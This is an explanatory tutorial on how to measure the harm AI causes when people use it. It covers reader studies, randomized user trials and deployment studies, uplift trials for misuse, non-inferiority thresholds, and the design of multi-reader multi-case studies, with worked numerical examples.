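# Measuring the Harm AI Causes in Use: Reader Studies, User Trials and Deployment Studies

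## Why an AI's accuracy differs from the accuracy of people using it

Developers usually score an AI system by giving it questions with known answers and counting its errors. That count does not show how often a doctor, a clerk or a patient will reach the right answer after reading the system's output. Studies of people working with AI measure how well people do a task with an AI system's help, and what harm follows when they get it wrong. For example, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues found that three chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given medical scenarios directly, while members of the public who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%.

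*AI-alone accuracy* is how often the system is right when it works without a human user. *Unassisted accuracy* is how often comparable people are right without the AI, using whatever else they normally would. *Assisted accuracy* is how often people are right when they can use the AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection* compares the accuracy of software that marks suspected cancers on chest X-rays with that of doctors working with and without it. Nine general physicians and nine radiologists judged each image on their own, then looked at the software's marks and gave a final answer. The software alone caught 66% of the cancers. The general physicians caught 47% unassisted and 60% assisted, and the radiologists caught 51% and 60%. The general physicians therefore gained 13 points with the software's help but still ended 6 points below the software alone. This shortfall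 doesn't prove that they should have deferred to the software, since a reader who dismisses marks may be dismissing false alarms as well as cancers.

Comparing numbers from separate studies is a poor substitute for measuring all three on the same cases. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* reports that six breast-imaging products that won US approval on software-only tests caught 91.8% of cancers on average, while five products tested with human readers caught 80.4%. The products and the images differed, so the 11-point gap does not measure the effect of adding a human.

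### Readers, cases and the right answer

The oldest method of measuring assisted accuracy grew out of tuberculosis screening. After the Second World War, the US Veterans Administration had a large and growing stock of chest films and wanted to know which of four X-ray techniques found the disease best. Jacob Yerushalmy, the statistician who analysed the comparison, described it in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947). Staff X-rayed some 1,200 people at one veterans' institution with all four techniques, and five specialists independently read every set of films. On the large celluloid films, the accepted standard, one specialist marked 50 people as positive and another marked 100.

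The specialists were also inconsistent in their own readings. One of them called 59 people positive on the standard films and then missed between 24% and 30% of them on each of the other, cheaper techniques. He also read the standard films twice, a few months apart, and his first reading missed 22% of the people he called positive on the second. Most of the apparent weakness of the cheaper techniques therefore came from his own inconsistency.

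There was also no independent record of who was ill, so Yerushalmy used a majority vote. He counted as positive the 61 people whom at least three of the five specialists had called positive on the standard film, and applied the same rule to the other techniques. Each of those techniques then missed 10% of the 61, and the differences between them disappeared. Lysen describes the alarm that followed in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*. The 1947 results and a 1949 follow-up by the radiologist Henry Garland showed that specialists disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands soon ran their own versions.

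These studies use terms that date from the era of X-ray film. A *reader* is a person who judges cases, whether or not the cases are images. A *case* is one item to be judged, such as a patient's scan or a written scenario. The *reference standard* is the evidence or panel vote that determines the right answer. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that the reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that the reader clears.

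A reader who raises the alarm more readily can catch more tumours but may also flag more clear scans. Suppose a reader rates ten scans for suspicion from 1 to 5. Four of the scans show a tumour, and the reader gives these 5, 4, 3 and 2. The six clear scans get 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The patients' care depends on the lowest rating at which the reader decides to act.

| Reader acts on ratings of | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct calls |
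|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 1 of 4 (25%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 7 of 10 |
| 4 and above | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 7 of 10 |
| 3 and above | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 7 of 10 |
| 2 and above | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 7 of 10 |

The reader is 70% accurate in every row, but the errors range from three missed tumours to three false alarms. Accuracy alone is even more misleading when the condition is rare. Metz (2006) notes in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* that if 1% of patients have a disease, a system that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate.

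Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, curve. The area under it, the *AUC*, is the chance that a random positive case gets a more suspicious rating than a random negative one. The ten scans make 24 pairs of one tumour and one clear scan. The reader rates the tumour higher in 18 pairs, the same in 3 and lower in 3. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 19.5/24, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Engineers developed the method in the early 1950s to assess radar operators, and Lee Lusted brought it into medicine in the 1960s. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, attributes its move into medicine to the tuberculosis studies and the disagreement they had exposed.

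An AUC describes how well a reader can tell cases apart across all thresholds, but patients' care depends on the threshold the reader actually uses. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends reporting both an ROC measure and the sensitivity and specificity of explicit decisions, such as whether to call a patient back.

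### The assisted-error identity

Every assisted decision starts from an AI output that is either right or wrong, and in both situations the person may end up right or wrong. Adding the two ways of ending up wrong gives

assisted error = P(AI wrong) × P(person ends wrong, given AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(person ends wrong, given AI right)

When an AI's outputs can be marked right or wrong, its users' error rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often users end up wrong when it is wrong, and how often they end up wrong when it is right. For example, a hypothetical AI answers questions about whether two medicines are safe together and is wrong 5% of the time. People using it at home end up wrong in 60% of the cases where the AI is wrong, because they believe it, and in 20% of the cases where it is right, because they misread or disregard it. Their error rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 ×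 0.20 = 22%. Pharmacists who check the same AI's answers end up wrong in 20% of the cases where it is wrong and 1% of the cases where it is right, so their error rate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 1.95%. The home users err about eleven times as often as the pharmacists, although both groups use the same AI.

In 1,000 questions, the home users make 220 errors, 190 of them after the AI has answered correctly. If a developer removed all the AI's errors and the users' habits stayed the same, the users' error rate would fall from 22% to 20%. Halving how often users go wrong after a correct AI answer would instead lower it to 12.5%.

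The pharmacists' error rate is lower than the AI's 5% because they correct more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as AI improves. At a 5% error rate, the AI gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so users who correct half its errors do better than the AI only if they change fewer than 2.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At a 1% error rate, the limit is about 0.5%. In practice, people often fail to do better than the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

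Their own experiment provides measured values for the identity. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 on listings chosen so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the overall advice followed it in 67.8% of the cases where it was right and overrode it in 43.8% of the cases where it was wrong. With only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always gives the right one, so assisted accuracy was 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438 = 61.8%. These participants would have scored 75% if they had always followed the advice. Another group saw the same advice with more detail and explanations and reached 66.9%, mostly because they followed it more often, including when it was wrong.

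The AI's accuracy and how often people follow it overall are not enough to calculate how accurate those people will be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and that people follow 66.7% of the time. They score 100% if they override it only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right. A study therefore has to record what people did separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

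The identity also leaves out what people would have done without AI. The home users' 22% error rate would be an improvement if they would have erred 30% of the time on their own, but a decline if they would have erred 15% of the time. Mishra and colleagues gave AI advice to every participant, so their experiment cannot show whether the advice helped. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people with a baseline, separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. On low-confidence questions, showing people the AI's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

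### From output to harm

A wrong decision does not always lead to injury. The outcome depends on what the user asks, what the AI answers, what the user understands, what the user does, and what follows. For example, someone taking the blood thinner warfarin might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain and forget to mention the warfarin. The chatbot says yes, which is reasonable for most adults but dangerous for this user. If the user does mention warfarin, the warning might come in the fourth paragraph of a reply that the user stops reading after the second. A user who reads the warning might still try to buy the tablets, only for a pharmacist to intervene. Most users who do take both drugs for a few days will come to no serious harm.

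A test of the AI alone measures only its answers to questions that the tester has written out in full. Even in radiology, where an image takes the place of the question, the user's decision depends on more than the AI's output. The FDA lists when the software's marks appear, their size, shape and number, and what the user knows about the kinds of abnormality the software can find. Changing any of these can change the accuracy of people using the software without changing the accuracy of the software alone.

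Metz describes six levels for judging the value of a diagnostic test in radiology, devised by a committee of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements: the physical quality of the result, its accuracy, its effects on the doctor's thinking, on treatment and on the patient's health, and its value to society. Patients and doctors care most about the effect on health, but the lower levels are almost always easier to measure, and most imaging studies stop at accuracy.

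Researchers can sometimes estimate a higher level from a lower one by adding assumptions. If one wrong decision in fifty led to an injury, the home users above would suffer 4.4 injuries per thousand questions and the pharmacists' patients about 0.4. The one-in-fifty assumption is weak because some errors are more dangerous than others. Wrongly avoiding a safe painkiller prolongs a sore back, while wrongly taking a dangerous one may cause bleeding. An error rate that counts both equally is a poor measure of *realized harm*, the harm that follows from what people actually do with an AI's output. It is also a poor measure when users intend to cause damage, because correct answers are then more dangerous than wrong ones.

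### Three families of study

In a *reader study*, readers judge a fixed set of cases with and without the AI, and researchers score both sets of judgments against the reference standard. The usual form is the *multi-reader multi-case* (MRMC) study. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) explains that MRMC analysis accounts for differences among both readers and cases, so the results apply to readers and cases outside the study. Researchers see the AI's answer and the reader's decision, and infer how the reader interpreted the output. They do not see what a user would have asked, because they chose the cases, and when they use stored cases, the readers' decisions do not affect the patients' care. They also tend to include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see, which the FDA warns will probably change how readers perform.

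A *randomized user trial* randomly assigns people to do a task with or without the AI. This makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to access to the AI. If the AI is a chatbot, participants write their own questions, and the transcripts show both the questions and the chatbot's replies. Participants' final answers show how much of those replies they took in. The trial therefore covers the whole process from question to decision, though the decision is usually a stated choice in an invented scenario. In a medical trial, for example, people might be more or less careful if the symptoms were their own.

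A *prospective study of real use* follows people as they use the AI in their ordinary work or lives, sometimes with random assignment. It is the only type of study that observes both what people do and what happens as a result. It often captures less of what happens between the AI's output and the person's action. A hospital record, for example, shows the treatment and perhaps the AI's output, but seldom what the doctor understood. This type of study also needs many participants, because serious harm is rare. The FDA accepts that a field test may be impractical when a disease is so rare that researchers would have to enrol too many patients.

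A reader study can be much smaller than a screening trial and reach a different result, as an example from before the current wave of AI shows. The DMIST trial compared digital mammograms with film in 42,760 women undergoing screening. Among women with dense breasts, a difficult group, digital images had an AUC of 0.78 and film 0.68. VIPER, a later reader study, collected 20,382 laboratory readings of images from 716 women in that trial. Gallas reports that it detected no difference in AUC between digital and film.

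## Choosing the question, the comparison and the type of study

Researchers need to know what decision the result will inform before they choose between a reader study, a user trial and a study of real use. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI aid and a developer deciding whether to block a topic might run similar trials but hope for opposite results.

### Mistakes and misuse

Suppose researchers ask people to work out a chemistry procedure and give half of them a chatbot. Of those with the chatbot, 30% succeed, compared with 20% of those without it. The ten-point increase is a benefit if the participants represent laboratory trainees, but a harm if they represent people who want to make a poison.

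Researchers studying harm from people's mistakes hope that AI improves performance, or at least does not lower it, but those studying misuse hope to find no improvement, because in misuse, better performance is the harm. Refusals also have to be judged differently, since a chatbot that declines to discuss drug doses has failed a worried parent but may have stopped a poisoner. A developer concerned about both mistakes and misuse needs two studies, with different participants and tasks.

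The average result is a fair summary of how well a medical aid works, provided researchers also check the groups in which errors are most likely. It is a poorer summary of misuse, because one capable and determined person can do damage that many incompetent people cannot. The consequences of a wrong conclusion also differ. A hospital that wrongly believes an aid works wastes money and may hurt patients, whereas a developer may release a model to everyone if it wrongly believes the model gives attackers no help.

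### Compared with what?

The measured effect of AI always depends on what it is compared with. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how language models change human performance. Some studies limited the comparison group to basic internet search, while others gave it access to human experts or other software.

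The choice can change the answer. Suppose members of the public read descriptions of symptoms and decide where to seek care, and 62% of those using a new chatbot decide correctly. This figure and those below are invented.

| Comparison | Correct | Difference for the new chatbot | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no tools | 40% | +22 points | The chatbot's value to someone with nothing else to consult |
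| People with internet search | 52% | +10 points | The gain from opening the chatbot instead of a search engine |
| People doing what they normally do | 57% | +5 points | The change to expect when the product comes out |
| People with the previous model | 60% | +2 points | The value of the upgrade |
| The new chatbot alone | 85% | −23 points | The accuracy that goes missing between chatbot and user |

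A health service that releases the chatbot should expect the 5-point difference from current practice. That difference is smaller than the one for search because many people already phone a nurse or use another chatbot. An advertiser could truthfully claim 22 points, and a critic could object, also truthfully, that users do far worse than the chatbot, but neither comparison measures the change from current practice.

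In misuse studies, comparing a new model only with the previous one can hide a gradual increase in risk. If a developer responds only to gains of at least 10 points and each new model adds 4, five releases add 20 points without triggering a response. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Comparing each model with a fixed older baseline, such as internet search without AI, shows the accumulated change. But this comparison overstates what the newest model adds when attackers can already use rival models, so a developer may need both comparisons.

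A trial also measures how well people perform with AI at one point in time. Another expert complained that safety researchers often want to know how well people will perform after several more years of practice with AI, and that readers confuse the two.

### The meanings of "uplift"

Researchers often call the difference between people with and without AI "uplift", but they use the word in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several of these uses. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI safety institute reserves "uplift studies" for work on how bad actors might use AI to do real-world harm. The AI developer Anthropic uses the word mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, without defining a method. OpenAI, also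 an AI developer, seldom uses it, and has applied it to how much one model improves on another, which involves no human performance. "A 20% uplift" could therefore describe faster office work, a more capable attacker or a better benchmark score.

The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes an improvement, when AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for the same reason, but keep it because policymakers use it. Researchers who expect a gain may also design and report their studies accordingly. The guidelines instead use a description in which researchers must state their comparison: a randomized trial estimating the effect of a named AI system on a named human outcome, for a named population, compared with a named alternative.

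The word *uplift* is established in misuse research, where the concern is an increase in ability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines *harmful capability uplift* as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model beyond what conventional tools already allow. An *uplift trial* compares people who have access to AI with people who don't, to measure how much access changes what they can do. The change may be zero or negative.

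### Which outcome to count

Outcomes late in the chain from AI output to injury matter most, but they are rarer and take longer to appear.

A trial in Kenya covered nearly the whole chain. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Officers in the comparison group provided usual care, using the same record system with the AI switched off. The officers in the trial saw 9,691 enrolled patients in 16 clinics.

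Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They rated 92% of the AI's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases. In a separate review of 2,000 consultations, officers with the AI were more likely to write an appropriate treatment plan. Within 14 days, however, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. Only 31 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis died or went into hospital.

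The AI looks like a success if we consider only the treatment plans, but a disappointment if we consider only treatment failure. Both findings can be true because many patients in primary care get better whatever the plan says, and a better plan helps only if the patient can follow it. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events. The MASAI trial of AI in Swedish breast screening enrolled about that many women.

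An earlier outcome is a reasonable substitute when other evidence links it to the later one. Misuse researchers have to use a substitute because they cannot let participants carry out an attack. Trials in biology and cybersecurity use harmless stand-in tasks or written plans. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that performance on a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest as an example that it should explain more than 25% of the variation, which would leave up to three-quarters unexplained. The check can also only compare tasks that are safe to run, so researchers must still assume that the results carry over to the dangerous task.

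### Superiority, non-inferiority and thresholds

Researchers also have to decide what kind of claim they want the study to support. A *superiority* claim is that people do better with the AI. A *non-inferiority* claim is that people do not do worse with the AI by more than a margin fixed in advance. A *threshold* claim is that an effect has passed, or stayed below, a level that someone has judged dangerous.

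All three depend on the *confidence interval*, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains the usual rules. Superiority requires the whole 95% interval to lie on the better side of zero, while non-inferiority allows the interval to cross zero as long as it doesn't reach the margin.

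Suppose a hospital tests an AI prescribing aid and will accept at most one extra serious error per 100 patients. Doctors make serious errors for 3.6% of patients without the aid and 4.0% with it, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. The conclusion depends on how many patients the trial included.

| Patients in each group | 95% interval for extra errors (points) | Significant difference? | Within the 1-point margin? |
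|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.28 to +2.08 | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | −0.13 to +0.93 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | +0.03 to +0.77 | Yes, more errors | Yes |

With 1,000 patients in each group, the hospital could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the data are compatible with 2 extra errors per 100 patients, twice its margin. The phrase means only that the trial could not rule out a difference of zero, which is more likely in a smaller trial. With 20,000 patients in each group, the aid is measurably worse but still passes. Whether it should pass depends on how sensible the margin was. Across 100,000 patients, a 1-point margin permits up to 1,000 extra serious errors, which the hospital would have to justify by some other benefit.

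The Kenyan trial shows the same problem with real data. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, and estimated that the AI led to between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If they had set a margin of 5 extra failures per 1,000 beforehand, the AI would have met it. The odds of death or hospitalization were 0.77 times as high with AI, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data fit both a large reduction and almost a doubling. The researchers describe the AI as safe because reviewers attributed no serious event to it, but they caution that the trial does not establish equal safety and had no preset non-inferiority framework.

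Carelessness makes it harder for a superiority trial to succeed but easier for a non-inferiority trial, because the groups become more alike if participants ignore the AI or the comparison group gains access to it. The European Medicines Agency warns that this can make the result of a non-inferiority trial uninterpretable. In Kenya, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI. The researchers corrected it quickly, but a trial designed to show that AI does no harm would have to treat such *contamination* as a bias in the AI's favour.

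Even a formally correct result can depend on the form in which the answers are given. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares a language model, working alone, with two intensive care specialists in predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage. The model was non-inferior in all three phases of the illness. However, the specialists had used four risk categories, while the model had given exact probabilities. When the researchers reduced the model's answers to the same four categories, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

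An *equivalence* claim means that the difference between two options falls within a set margin in either direction. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a blinded comparison of AI suggestions with the decisions clinicians had made, with a margin of one disputed or missing item per visit. This count weights all errors equally, so it is a weak basis for a claim about harm.

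### Reporting three scores

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every misuse study report how well people do alone, the AI does alone and the two do together. The uplift ratio, U, is the combined score divided by the human score. The synergy ratio, S, is the combined score divided by the better of the two separate scores, so it exceeds 1 only if the combined score is higher than both. If people score 10%, the AI 80% and the two together 50%, U is 5 and S is 0.63.

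Few studies measure how people perform alone, how the AI performs alone and how the two perform together. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to gather 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Studies that test the AI alone may differ from the rest in other ways, so this second average may not apply to the other comparisons. The pattern also doesn't hold in every study. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, outperformed GPT-4o alone.

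A low synergy ratio does not mean that the risk of misuse is low. In the example above, people do worse than the AI they are using but still become five times as capable. With practice, they might reach the AI's 80% or even exceed it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people improved with AI even on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

The uplift ratio also has weaknesses. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a U of 5, but the first adds 4 successes per 100 attempts and the second adds 60. If nobody succeeds without AI, U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has created a new capability. In a small trial, an infinite U can easily occur by luck. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI and each group has ten members, there is a 24% chance that nobody succeeds without AI and at least one person succeeds with it. Some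 of the published misuse trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list had only 8 or 10 people per group. Reporting the three scores themselves, with their intervals, avoids the problem.

### Testing against a danger threshold

AI developers often promise in their safety policies to act once a model gives "material" or "significant" help to would-be attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon's policy for relying on "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have since proposed a definition in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They count uplift as material if people with AI score significantly higher on some measure of their plans and the gain is at least 10% of that measure's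 range. Both conditions must hold when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one.

They applied the rule to written plans from 527 non-experts, some of whom had access to an unreleased AI model and others only to an internet search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which were AI-assisted. They rated 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level, depending on the type of weapon, but uplift was material only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

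Fixing the rule beforehand stops a developer from choosing a lenient definition after seeing the results. But the scores are expert guesses about feasibility, because nobody carried out the plans, and the 10% cut-off is a judgment. The people who revised their plans with AI also had a second session. No group had a second session without AI, so the revision scores mix the effect of AI with the effect of extra time. Requiring gains on both new and revised plans guards against that bias, but it can also hide danger, because a real attacker might well start with a plan. With chemical weapons, AI improved the operational side of revised plans but not of new ones, so the rule did not count the improvement.

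An estimate below the threshold is also weak evidence that the effect is tolerable. Suppose AI raises a score on a ten-point scale by 0.9 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.6. Under the rule, this counts as no material uplift because the gain is below the 1-point cut-off, yet the data are compatible with a gain well above 1. To show that the effect is tolerable, the whole interval would have to lie below 1. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which follows the same logic as a non-inferiority test.

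The 2026 proposals also differ in how much evidence they require before declaring an effect. Gupta and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 significance cut-off by the number of tests. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend 0.005 for new claims about AI, to keep false findings out of a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 0.05, lenient corrections and a trial large enough to detect a dangerous effect 95% of the time. With 45 people using AI and 90 working without it, roughly the numbers Gupta and colleagues had for each type of weapon, a trial would miss a true increase of half a standard deviation in a score about 22% of the time at 0.05, 53% at 0.005 and 61% with a Bonferroni correction for twenty scores. The stricter cut-offs suit a company that wants to advertise a benefit, but in misuse studies they wrongly put the burden of proof on whoever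 claims that the AI is dangerous.

### Matching the study to the decision

Reader studies leave out the questions that users write, so they suit software that marks scans better than they suit chatbots. A developer considering a misuse safeguard can act on weaker evidence than a hospital buying an AI aid, because the developer can loosen an unnecessary safeguard later but cannot undo an attack.

| Decision | Comparison | Main outcome | Claim to test | Type of study |
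|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve software that marks suspected cancers on scans | The same readers without it | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC | Superiority, or non-inferiority if the software saves time | Multi-reader multi-case study |
| Introduce a language-model aid in clinics | Usual care | Treatment failure, hospitalization and death | Non-inferiority on harm, superiority on a stated benefit | Prospective randomized study of real use |
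| Release a health chatbot to the public | Whatever people normally use | Decisions about whether and where to seek care | Non-inferiority, including in the groups most at risk | Randomized user trial |
| Replace the chatbot's model with a newer one | The previous model and a fixed older baseline | The same decisions | Non-inferiority to both | Repeat of the user trial |
| Decide whether a model needs a misuse safeguard | Publicly available tools without the model | Success at a harmless stand-in task | Whole interval below the danger threshold; otherwise add the safeguard | Uplift trial |

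## Setting up a multi-reader multi-case study

Most of the choices that can bias a multi-reader multi-case study are made before anyone looks at an image. The FDA's 2022 guidance, which is still current, covers software that marks suspicious areas on scans, but not software that suggests a diagnosis or sorts urgent cases. The guidance isn't binding, but a US regulation requires makers of certain image-analysis products to show that their software improves readers' performance, so a company that departs from the guidance must convince the FDA of that improvement some other way.

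Many published studies are small. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 reader studies of AI for cancer imaging. The studies had a median of 5.5 readers and 159.5 sets of images, and on average about half the cases were cancerous.

### Recruiting readers

The readers should resemble the people who will use the AI. The FDA warns that a handful of readers from one clinic may not represent everyone who will use the software, because they share training and habits. *Reading High Breast Density Mammograms* (2020) compared radiologists from Australia with radiologists from Hong Kong and Guangdong on the same 60 mammograms. Among radiologists under 40, the Australians found 71% of the lesions and the Chinese found 52%. An aid that points out lesions could help the second group more, so a trial in one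 place could misjudge its value in the other.

Readers who lack the usual training can make an aid look especially good. In one study that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, two general radiologists judged whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye, which head and neck specialists normally do. Their specificity rose from 48% without the AI to 96% with it. This result is useful to a hospital with no such specialists, but it is weak evidence of what the AI would add elsewhere.

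Researchers can recruit volunteers, draw readers at random from a list, or fill quotas for each type of hospital and level of experience. Volunteers are the cheapest but may be unusually keen on AI. If the readers' unaided accuracy is far from what the intended users achieve in practice, the sample may not represent those users. Finding enough readers is also hard. VIPER, the mammography project described earlier, needed 20 readers for each of five sub-studies. According to Gallas, the researchers found 42 people instead of 100 and let many of them take part more than once, with different cases each time.

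### Sampling and enriching the cases

The safest way to choose cases is to take every eligible patient in order from each hospital. This stops researchers from favoring clear images over awkward ones. The developer must not have used the same cases to build the AI. The FDA also discourages testing a retrained AI on old test cases, since its developers may have tuned it to them. Researchers can check whether the sample is representative by comparing the patients' ages, disease stages and scanner types with those of the people the AI is meant for.

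A consecutive sample may contain very little disease. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that about 0.3% of screening mammograms show cancer. At that rate, a study with 100 cancers would need about 33,000 mammograms. If 12 readers judged each one with and without AI, they would make about 800,000 readings. Researchers therefore use *enrichment*: they include a higher proportion of diseased cases, difficult cases or cases the AI gets wrong than occurs in practice. With 100 cancers and 100 clear mammograms, the same readers would make only 4,800 readings.

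Enrichment makes a positive result look more reliable than it would be in practice. Suppose readers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In a study where half of 1,000 patients have cancer, they flag 400 patients correctly and 50 wrongly, so 89% of the people they flag have cancer. Among 1,000 patients in a clinic where 1% have cancer, they flag 8 correctly and 99 wrongly, and the figure falls to 7%. Researchers can correct for this if they know how common the disease is in the clinic.

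Changes in the readers' behaviour are harder to correct for. Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, spacing them out over nine months so that only about 1% of the women screened had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They also raised more false alarms, 27% against 20%, though this difference could have been due to chance.

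The setting changed along with the prevalence, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Trueblood (2019) describes an experiment that kept the setting the same, though it tested beginners. Separate groups of undergraduates, 57 in all, looked for cancerous blood cells. Those who saw few cancerous cells missed more of them, and those who saw many raised more false alarms. Hiding the prevalence from readers may not help much, because Willis (2012) suggests that junior doctors reading X-rays adjust their threshold according to the results they have just seen.

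The AUC is more robust because it covers all thresholds. Gallas reports that VIPER's readers had nearly identical ROC curves whether 11%, 29% or 50% of the cases were cancers, although they called back more women as cancer became more common. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, however, readers' confidence ratings rose as an abnormality became rarer, by about as much for images with it as for images without it. Because the shift can go either way, researchers have no standard correction for sensitivity and specificity.

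An AI aid adds a complication that was absent from VIPER, which compared two kinds of image. If the software has the sensitivity and specificity in the example above, nearly nine in ten of the images it marks in an enriched study contain cancer, but in the clinic more than nine in ten of its marks are false alarms. Readers who learn to trust the marks during the study might well ignore them at work, so even a stable AUC may not carry over to the clinic.

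Researchers can also add difficult cases, which the FDA calls a stress test. The FDA encourages this because smaller studies can then cover important subgroups, but it warns that a study will overstate the AI's benefit if the AI helps most with difficult cases. It also recommends against choosing cases based on the AI's performance on them, because a company could then pick the ones the AI got right.

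Researchers studying how people respond to wrong AI advice have a good reason to break that last rule. If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 errors, too few to learn much from. Researchers might raise the number to 40. Suppose readers are then wrong in half of the cases where the AI is wrong and 4% of the cases where it is right. Their raw error rate is 13.2%, but weighting the AI's errors back to 5% of cases lowers it to 6.3%. Reporting the raw rate would therefore more than double the apparent error rate. Even the weighted rate assumes that readers trust the AI as much as they would if it erred on only 5% of cases.

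### Fixing the reference standard

Researchers can establish the correct answer for each case with a biopsy, with later scans and medical records, or with a panel of experts. A biopsy is usually the strongest evidence, but doctors order one only when they already suspect something. Suppose 100 women have cancer and their radiologists send 80 of them for biopsy. A study of only the women with biopsies leaves out the 20 cancers that the radiologists missed, which may be the ones an AI would help with most. Following up the women who seemed healthy reduces this *verification bias*. Evans and colleagues, for example, required at least two years without evidence of cancer before counting a mammogram as clear.

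A panel can judge every case, but its mistakes affect readers' scores. If the panel overlooks a small tumour that the AI marks, readers who correctly accept the mark lose credit. Frequent disagreement within the panel is a warning sign, as are cases in which the AI and most readers agree with each other but not with the panel.

The FDA asks companies to report how many experts decided the correct answers, what they knew about each patient and how they resolved disagreements. It also says these experts should not be readers in the study. Yerushalmy's five tuberculosis specialists filled both roles, so each helped to set the standard for judging his own readings. A single expert's judgment is an even weaker standard, but one study in Zhao and colleagues' review relied on a single senior radiologist. Researchers should always settle the answers before they see any of the readers' results, and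 the panel should not see the AI's output.

### Fully crossed and split-plot designs

In a *fully crossed* design, every reader judges every case with and without the AI. This gives the most precise result for a given number of cases. In a *split-plot* design, researchers divide the readers and cases into blocks, and each group of readers judges only the cases in its own block, again with and without the AI. For the same number of readings, this gives a more precise result than a fully crossed design, but it needs more cases.

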